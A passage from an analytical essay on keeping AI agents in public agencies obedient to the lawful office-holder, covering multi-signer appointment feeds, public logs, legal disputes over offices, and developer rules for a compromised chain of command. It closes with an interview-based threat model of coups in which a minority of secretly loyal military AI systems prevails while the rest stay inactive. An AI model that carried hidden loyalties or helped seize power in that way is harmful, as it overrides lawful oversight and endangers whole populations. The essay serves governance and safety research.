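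The agency could also require fewer signatures to pause the agent than to install a new Director. If two signers can stop the agent from obeying Hale but three must agree to install Pike, an abuser has only a 0.05% chance of being able to block the pause, but an 8.1% chance of being able to stop the agent without cause. That second risk is tolerable where staff can enter urgent suspensions by hand.

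These figures depend on the signers being independent. If all five copy the ministry's list, whoever controls the list controls every signature, and the risk of forgery returns to 10%. Each signer should therefore examine the appointment order itself and confirm that the appointment met any legal conditions. Smaller connections between signers also raise the risk. If there is a 1% chance that one event compromises all five at once, such as an attack on a company that supplies their signing software, the risk of forgery when three of five must sign doubles from 0.9% to 1.8%.

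If the 10% is a yearly risk and captured signers stay captured, each signer has a 65% chance of being captured within ten years. The chance that an abuser then controls at least three is about 77%. A scheme that looks very safe in its first year therefore needs regular audits, new keys and replacement signers.

### Public logs and delays

Signers can also make abuse easier to detect by publishing every record in an append-only log, a public list that allows additions but no changes or deletions. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, a short code calculated from that entry's text. Altering an old entry changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry, and anyone with an earlier copy of the log can see the difference.

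A log helps only if it includes everything that takes effect. In July 2025, xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts by quoting a prompt that told the chatbot not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. The company updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

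The agent can also reject any record that arrives without proof that it is in the log. Major web browsers already apply this rule to the certificates that identify websites. A dishonest operator might still show the agent one version of the log and the public another, so outside monitors need to compare the hashes they receive with those the agent receives.

Such a log makes it very difficult to name a false Director in secret, but someone could still withhold the record of a real one, because the log can't contain a record that nobody has signed. To catch this, someone has to notice that the gazette announced Pike's appointment but the log still lists Hale. Pike, the board and the contractors' lawyers all have an obvious reason to check. For AI in the US executive branch, O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of sending automatic, real-time updates to committees of Congress, which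 would make a rival institution responsible for watching.

Those watchers need time to act, which is a reason to publish each record some time before it takes effect. For a planned handover, this delay does almost no harm. The ministry could publish Pike's record a week before it takes effect at noon on 15 September, giving anyone who doubted it time to object. Most amendments also come with enough notice to allow a delay.

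A sudden dismissal is harder to handle. If the agent waits a week before accepting Pike, it should obey nobody in the meantime, because the dismissal may be meant to stop Hale. But a week without the agent would be disruptive, and an abuser could cause that disruption repeatedly by publishing false dismissals. A one-day delay may be a better compromise for a licensing agency, where a court can quickly lift a wrongful suspension. An AI that controlled weapons or destroyed records would justify a longer delay, because no court can undo the result.

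Courts can also reduce what an abuser stands to gain. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss rules that would cancel the legal effect of official acts by AI agents that don't follow the law. A legislature could do the same for acts based on a false record. Every suspension ordered by a false Director would then be void from the start, though contractors would still suffer until someone discovered the fraud.

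### Who appoints the signers

Having five signers doesn't divide control if one person appoints enough of them. Suppose a record needs three signatures, and the minister chooses three of the five signers and can dismiss them at will. The minister, or anyone who gains control over the minister, can then name anyone as Director. The risk of forgery is back to at least 10%, even though the records carry several signatures.

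Spreading the appointments among three bodies does better. The ministry and the legislature could choose two signers each and the courts one, with three signatures required. No single body could then forge a record or block one. If each body controls the signers it appoints, any two of the three bodies could do either, and with a 10% chance of capture for each body, the risk is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

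This 2.8% is about three times the 0.9% in the table because the scheme effectively has three independent members, not five. Fixed terms would bring the figure closer to 0.9%, because signers could refuse a request from the body that appointed them without losing their posts. Choosing signers by lot from a large pool, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for judges, would make it harder to know in advance whom to bribe.

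The list of signers is also a record that someone has to update. If the ministry alone can publish a new list, it can replace the other four signers with its own staff and have them approve a false Director. Changing the list should therefore require at least as many of the existing signers' signatures as changing the Director, and a longer delay. This rule doesn't cover the original list, which the agency installs when it sets up the agent, or the power to replace the agent altogether. Whoever pays for the system usually controls both, so a legislature that wants to divide control of the feed also has to decide who may reinstall the software.

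## What an AI can do when an office or a law is disputed

Dividing control of a feed makes it harder to lie about who holds an office. But a feed can only report facts that someone has settled, so dividing control doesn't help when honest signers disagree, or when they all agree and a court later finds the appointment unlawful.

Suppose the licensing agent receives an order from Pike, and a human official doubts that Pike is the Director. The doubt could have any of three causes.

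1. **The news is late.** The ministry has dismissed Pike, but the feed still lists Pike. A right answer exists, and a telephone call can probably establish it.
2. **The appointment is under legal challenge.** The ministry did appoint Pike, and the feed is accurate about that, but a contractor argues in court that the ministry skipped a required step. Nobody can look up the answer because no court has given it.
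3. **Two authorities each certify a different person.** The ministry signs a record for Pike, and the board signs one for somebody else. Both signatures are valid.

Waiting an hour or a day before carrying out an order is a good response to late news. But lawsuits and rival certificates can last for years, and the agent has to do something in the meantime.

### Two acting directors

For more than seven months, two people claimed to be acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that supervises lenders. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described how this began in *English v. Trump* (2018). On 24 November 2017, the director, Richard Cordray, resigned, effective at midnight. He made his chief of staff, Leandra English, deputy director from noon, and announced at 2:30 p.m. that this would ensure an orderly succession. At about 8:50 p.m., the White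 House announced that Mick Mulvaney, the president's budget director, would be acting director from 12:01 a.m.

Each claimant could cite a statute. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the bureau, the deputy director shall serve as acting director in the director's "absence or unavailability". The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets the president fill many vacancies temporarily with an official the Senate has confirmed for another post. Both laws were in force, so a law feed could have given the correct wording of each without showing which one prevailed.

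The bureau's general counsel sided with Mulvaney on Saturday, and the heads of its six divisions did so on Sunday. The bureau's website listed Mulvaney, while English kept emailing staff as acting director. English sued on Sunday. The judge found that English was unlikely to win, and refused a temporary order on Tuesday and a longer injunction on 10 January 2018.

That finding wasn't a final ruling, and no appeal court decided who had been right. The appeal court heard arguments in April and dismissed the case on 13 July, according to a timeline from the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that filed a brief for members of Congress. The dispute had lasted 231 days, longer than the 210 days that an acting official can generally serve under the Vacancies Act.

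An AI that followed the bureau's website would have obeyed Mulvaney, as the staff did. With the feed, the result would have depended on who could publish to it that Friday. If the director signed the bureau's records, Cordray could have published one at 2:30 p.m., while he was still entitled to sign it, that put English in charge from midnight. A White House record for Mulvaney would have followed six hours later. An AI that trusted only the bureau's key would have obeyed English, and one that accepted the newest record from either issuer would have obeyed Mulvaney. The choice of which issuers to trust, a technical setting meant to stop forgers, would have determined whom the AI obeyed, even though the courts never finally answered the legal question.

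### Two boards and one store of gold

In the Venezuelan case, the rival certificates came from two claimants to the presidency. Nicolás Maduro claimed to have won the presidential election of May 2018, which the British government considered deeply flawed. In January 2019 Venezuela's National Assembly announced that Juan Guaidó was interim president, and Britain recognised him on 4 February. Each man appointed a board to run the Central Bank of Venezuela, which had gold worth about $1.95 billion at the Bank of England. The boards then issued conflicting instructions about nearly $1 billion of those reserves, according to the UK Supreme Court's case summary (2021).

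The law was also in dispute. Guaidó had appointed his board under a "transition statute" the Assembly had passed, but Venezuela's highest court had ruled the statute void. A feed would have listed it as in force if the Assembly ran the feed, and as void if the court did.

The English courts disagreed about the same British statement. The Commercial Court held that Britain had conclusively recognised Guaidó. In October 2020 the Court of Appeal found for Maduro's board in *Maduro Board v Guaidó Board* (2020) because, in its view, the statement left open whether Britain also accepted that Maduro was exercising a president's powers in fact. On 20 December 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected that reading in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021), holding that the statement was clear and that Britain did not recognise Maduro as president for any purpose.

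The judgment rests on the "one voice principle", under which British courts accept the executive's statement about who is a foreign head of state as conclusive. This is an exception to the rule that a feed can't settle a dispute, because the law gives the author of the record the power to decide the matter. A ministry's record of Pike's appointment can't settle the dispute, since it is only evidence of what the ministry did.

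Even a conclusive statement didn't end the case. Almost three years after Britain had recognised Guaidó, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the Commercial Court to decide whether to give effect to the Venezuelan rulings against the appointments he had made.

An AI at the Bank of England that followed a British feed would have treated Guaidó's board as acting for the gold's owner, and could have released gold before any judge considered the dispute. One that followed the official records in Caracas would have obeyed Maduro's board. The Bank obeyed neither board and asked the court whose instructions it was authorised to follow. English law has a procedure that lets someone holding disputed property leave the decision to a judge. The procedure suits gold because gold can stay in a vault without loss while the court decides.

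### Prosecutors whom the courts reject

US attorneys are the chief federal prosecutors in their districts. The attorney general may appoint an interim one for 120 days, after which the local federal judges may choose someone. A permanent appointment requires a Senate vote. In 2025 the Justice Department tried another way of putting several of President Trump's choices in office.

Sigal Chattah became interim US attorney for Nevada on 1 April 2025. She resigned just before her 120-day interim term ran out, and the attorney general named her "first assistant", the office's second-in-command (Sheehan, 2026, *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors*). Under the Vacancies Act, the first assistant can become acting head when the top post is empty. Defendants in several criminal cases objected, and in September 2025 a judge disqualified Chattah from those cases. The Ninth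 Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that ruling on 17 August 2026 (Law360, *Chattah Can't Serve As Acting Nevada US Atty, 9th Circ. Says*).

The ruling was on hold pending a decision by the Supreme Court, so Chattah was still running the office in November. SCOTUSblog's *Justices to consider disputes over transgender servicemembers, E. Jean Carroll's jury award* (2026) lists the case among those for the justices' private conference on 4 December, when they would consider whether to hear it. By then, sixteen months had passed since the end of Chattah's term, which the law limits to 120 days.

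An AI that followed the Justice Department's records would have obeyed Chattah throughout. A court ruling doesn't necessarily change those records. In November 2025 a judge held that Lindsey Halligan's appointment as interim US attorney in eastern Virginia was unlawful. The department's lawyers then directed that court filings continue to refer to Halligan as the US attorney, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Defeat on NJ Prosecutor Pick Doesn’t Derail Criminal Cases*.

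A name in a record also doesn't show what a ruling allows that person to do in the meantime. Four days after the Nevada decision, the appeals court for New York held that John Sarcone had been serving unlawfully as a top federal prosecutor when he subpoenaed the state's attorney general, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed* (2026). In September the court delayed the formal effect of its judgment but refused to suspend Sarcone's disqualification, according to the government's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* by Sauer, Duva and colleagues. An accurate record would therefore need to show which cases a person may not handle, which court ordered this, and whether the order is in effect.

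These disputes can also produce conflicting official documents. The Washington Examiner's *Tensions and deadlocks over Trump’s US attorney picks hit fever pitch* reported that when some judges used their power to appoint a US attorney after the 120 days, the deputy attorney general dismissed their choices by social media post. An agent could then have a genuine court order appointing someone and a genuine department statement removing them.

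Replacing the disputed official may not help either. In New Jersey, an appeal court found in December 2025 that Alina Habba had been serving unlawfully since 1 July, according to The Week's *Appeals court disqualifies US Attorney Alina Habba*. Habba stepped down, and three people took over. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Trio of NJ Successors to Habba Ruled Illegally Appointed* reports that a judge later ruled their appointments illegal too, but put the ruling on hold for an appeal. An agent that followed each change would still have been taking instructions from officials whose authority courts later ruled unlawful.

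### When a wrongly installed official's acts stand

Under the de facto officer doctrine, a court may treat an official's acts as valid even if the appointment was invalid, because cancelling them all would punish people who had no way of knowing about the defect. The US Supreme Court set out the classic version in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886). The office must lawfully exist. The official must also hold it under "color" of title, meaning with an appearance of right, such as a flawed appointment, so the doctrine does not cover a stranger with a stolen password.

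The doctrine is weaker against someone who objects promptly. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a defendant who had challenged the appointment of his military appeal judges while his case was still before them. So although a contractor can probably keep a licence issued by a wrongly appointed Director, a suspended contractor has a much better chance of overturning the suspension by immediately arguing that the Director had no right to order it.

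The outcomes of the recent prosecutor cases depended on a related distinction, whether the unlawfully appointed prosecutor had acted alone. The courts that ruled against Habba left the criminal cases in place because career prosecutors had handled them under her supervision, according to the ABA Journal. In Virginia, Halligan alone had sought and signed the indictments of former FBI director James Comey and New York attorney general Letitia James. Reason (2025) reports that the judge considered dismissal the right remedy where an unlawfully appointed prosecutor acts alone. The government had argued that the grand jury's decision to indict was enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed*, but the judge dismissed both cases. At the hearing of the government's appeal, two of the three judges appeared to agree that Halligan's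 appointment meant the cases could not proceed, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*.

The comparison with a licensing agency is loose because criminal procedure has its own rules. But if the agent suspends licences on the Director's word alone, it resembles Halligan's office more than Habba's, because nobody with undisputed authority has approved the suspension. The October amendment helps because the board's approval doesn't depend on whether the Director was validly appointed. An agency that replaces its career staff with AI may be removing the people whose authority would have kept its decisions valid.

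A drawback of the doctrine is that if early acts are likely to stand, a claimant has good reason to get into the office first and act fast.

### Five rules for the meantime

The table applies five possible rules to the cases. The entries for predicting the courts are judgements about what a careful lawyer might have expected.

| Rule | Consumer bureau | Venezuelan gold in London | Nevada's US attorney | Whom it favours |
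| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obey the last undisputed holder | Nobody, since Cordray had left | Maduro's board | Chattah, as the former interim holder | The incumbent, who gains from delay |
| Follow the current feed | Mulvaney | Guaidó's board | Chattah | Whoever writes the feed |
| Predict the courts | Probably Mulvaney | Probably Guaidó's board | Probably not Chattah, after the 2025 rulings | The claimant with the better legal case, if the courts are honest |
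| Do only routine and reversible acts | Continue existing work, but issue no new rules | Keep the accounts, but move no gold | Continue existing cases, but start none on Chattah's word | Whoever prefers things as they are |
| Stop | No action for up to 231 days | The gold stays in the vault | No action for sixteen months | Anyone who wants the office not to work |

Chattah's interim term in Nevada had a fixed end, and the dispute is about that limit. If an AI obeyed the last undisputed holder of the office, it would favor her by in effect removing the limit. Under this rule, anyone in her position could stay in control just by disputing who comes next, and every appeal would give them more time.

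Following the feed gives quick and consistent answers, and staff at the consumer bureau took much the same approach. But whoever writes the feed is often a party to the dispute, as the Justice Department is in all the prosecutor cases. Requiring several independent signers would help, although honest signers could disagree over a hard case and leave the agent with no valid record.

Predicting the courts is the only one of the five approaches that tries to get the law right. The agent has to predict the final outcome, because one that followed each new ruling in London would have accepted Guaidó's board, dropped it in October 2020 and accepted it again fourteen months later. But final outcomes can be hard to predict. The Justice Department argues that governments of both parties had used the first-assistant route for 25 years without meaningful objection, so an agent that reasoned from past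 practice in mid-2025 might well have backed Chattah. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a law-following AI run some legal risk and consult lawyers in hard cases. That seems sensible here, but the lawyers may work for one of the claimants.

The case for limiting the agent to routine and reversible acts rests on the same comparison of harms as the decision about impostors. If carrying out an invalid order does harm *c* and failing to carry out a valid one does harm *w*, the agent needs confidence above *c*/(*c* + *w*) that the person giving the order lawfully holds the office. In a real dispute, its confidence may stay near 50% for months, so whether it should carry out an order depends mostly on the act ordered. The examples below assume the agent is 60% confident and use invented values for *c* and *w*.

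| Order | Cost if invalid (*c*) | Cost of not acting if valid (*w*) | Confidence needed | At 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renew a licence | 1 | 5 | 17% | Act |
| Suspend a contractor whose scaffolding keeps collapsing | 10 | 20 | 33% | Act |
| Suspend a contractor for late paperwork | 10 | 2 | 83% | Hold |
| Delete the agency's records of past suspensions | 100 | 2 | 98% | Hold |

The de facto officer doctrine lowers *c* for ordinary acts, because a later court may let them stand. Judging what is reversible is the hard part. For example, a court can lift a small building firm's suspension after three months, but the firm may have closed by then.

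For serious orders, an agency can improve on all five rules by asking both claimants to approve them. If Pike and the rival both approve a suspension, it is valid whichever of them turns out to be Director, as long as it is otherwise lawful. This would have been possible at the consumer bureau, where both claimants kept coming to work. The agency would still need a rule for orders that only one claimant supports, because a claimant could refuse everything to make the office unworkable.

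The best time to choose that rule is before anyone knows whom it will help. A legislature could name a caretaker, such as the chair of the board, to take over urgent decisions when a dispute begins. The feed could then mark the office as disputed, and the agent would switch to the caretaker. That mark should require a court order or the agreement of several signers, because if filing a lawsuit were enough, any suspended contractor could displace the Director by suing.

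### Developers' rules on compromised authority

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 covers a related problem, in which someone falsely claims authority over the model itself. Under it, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour than about instructions to be more careful. If Claude has strong evidence that its chain of command has been compromised, for instance because someone has stolen its weights, it should withdraw its help and become passive. It should not deceive anyone, sabotage work or resist being shut down.

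The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by who issued them. By default, quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority. A model that finds a notice of appointment through a web search should therefore weigh it as information, but the notice alone doesn't oblige the model to follow any orders it contains.

Anthropic's guidance for a compromised chain of command is close to the rule of stopping. That suits stolen weights, where the model has no legitimate work to do. It suits a disputed public office less well, because the agency still has to license contractors and suspend dangerous ones. Both documents also deal mainly with who may instruct the model. If an agency has properly set up its agent to serve the Director, the chain of command from developer to agency is intact, and the dispute is about who the Director is.

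### A constitutional crisis with an automated military

The choice of rule matters most for armed forces. In August 2025, Filan interviewed Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind Forethought's report on coups, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Davidson argued that a government that automates its military will also build in an answer to whom the military supports in a constitutional crisis, whether or not anyone means to. At present, a power struggle settles that question. With an AI military there is "no default", because even doing nothing affects who wins.

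When a licensing agent stops, some work goes undone, but military AI systems that stop during a coup may let the plotters take the country. Davidson argues that a small group can win if everyone else believes it has already won and stays out of the way. If 10% of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a crisis, Davidson thinks the 10% would be enough.

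Filan worried that AI systems loyal to the law could make countries too stable. The United States exists because colonies broke away from Britain illegally, and an army of strictly law-following machines would presumably have stopped them. The law can also be unclear in ways nobody notices until it matters. Filan's half-serious example was that the US Constitution provides for an army and a navy but doesn't mention an air force.

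Davidson had previously thought that a sensible version of today's law would leave enough room for change, but he conceded that it might lock in too much. He raised the case of California declaring independence illegally, with broad support in the rest of the country. One option he offered was telling the AI to be wise and weigh everyone's interests in such a crisis, without always following the letter of the law. This would allow justified breaks with the law, but it would also let the AI decide which breaks are justified, and a would-be dictator could try to persuade it that his was.

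Davidson also suggested that the AI should act as it predicts the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith. The condition is there because judges might join a coup, and an AI that acted on a prediction of their actual ruling would then join it too. Filan objected that good faith is hard to define. Davidson replied that AI systems can work with loose terms like "reasonable", much as people do.

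That reply seems right about corrupt judges, whose rulings would often be easy to recognise. It is less convincing when judges disagree honestly. Nobody has suggested that the English judges in the Venezuelan case acted in bad faith, yet they reached opposite conclusions about one short statement. In a crisis that divided honest judges, an automated army's prediction would in effect be the decision, and the court might never have a chance to correct it. Davidson also wants military systems to report to many different people instead of one, which would leave some of the decision to people who can see the particular crisis.
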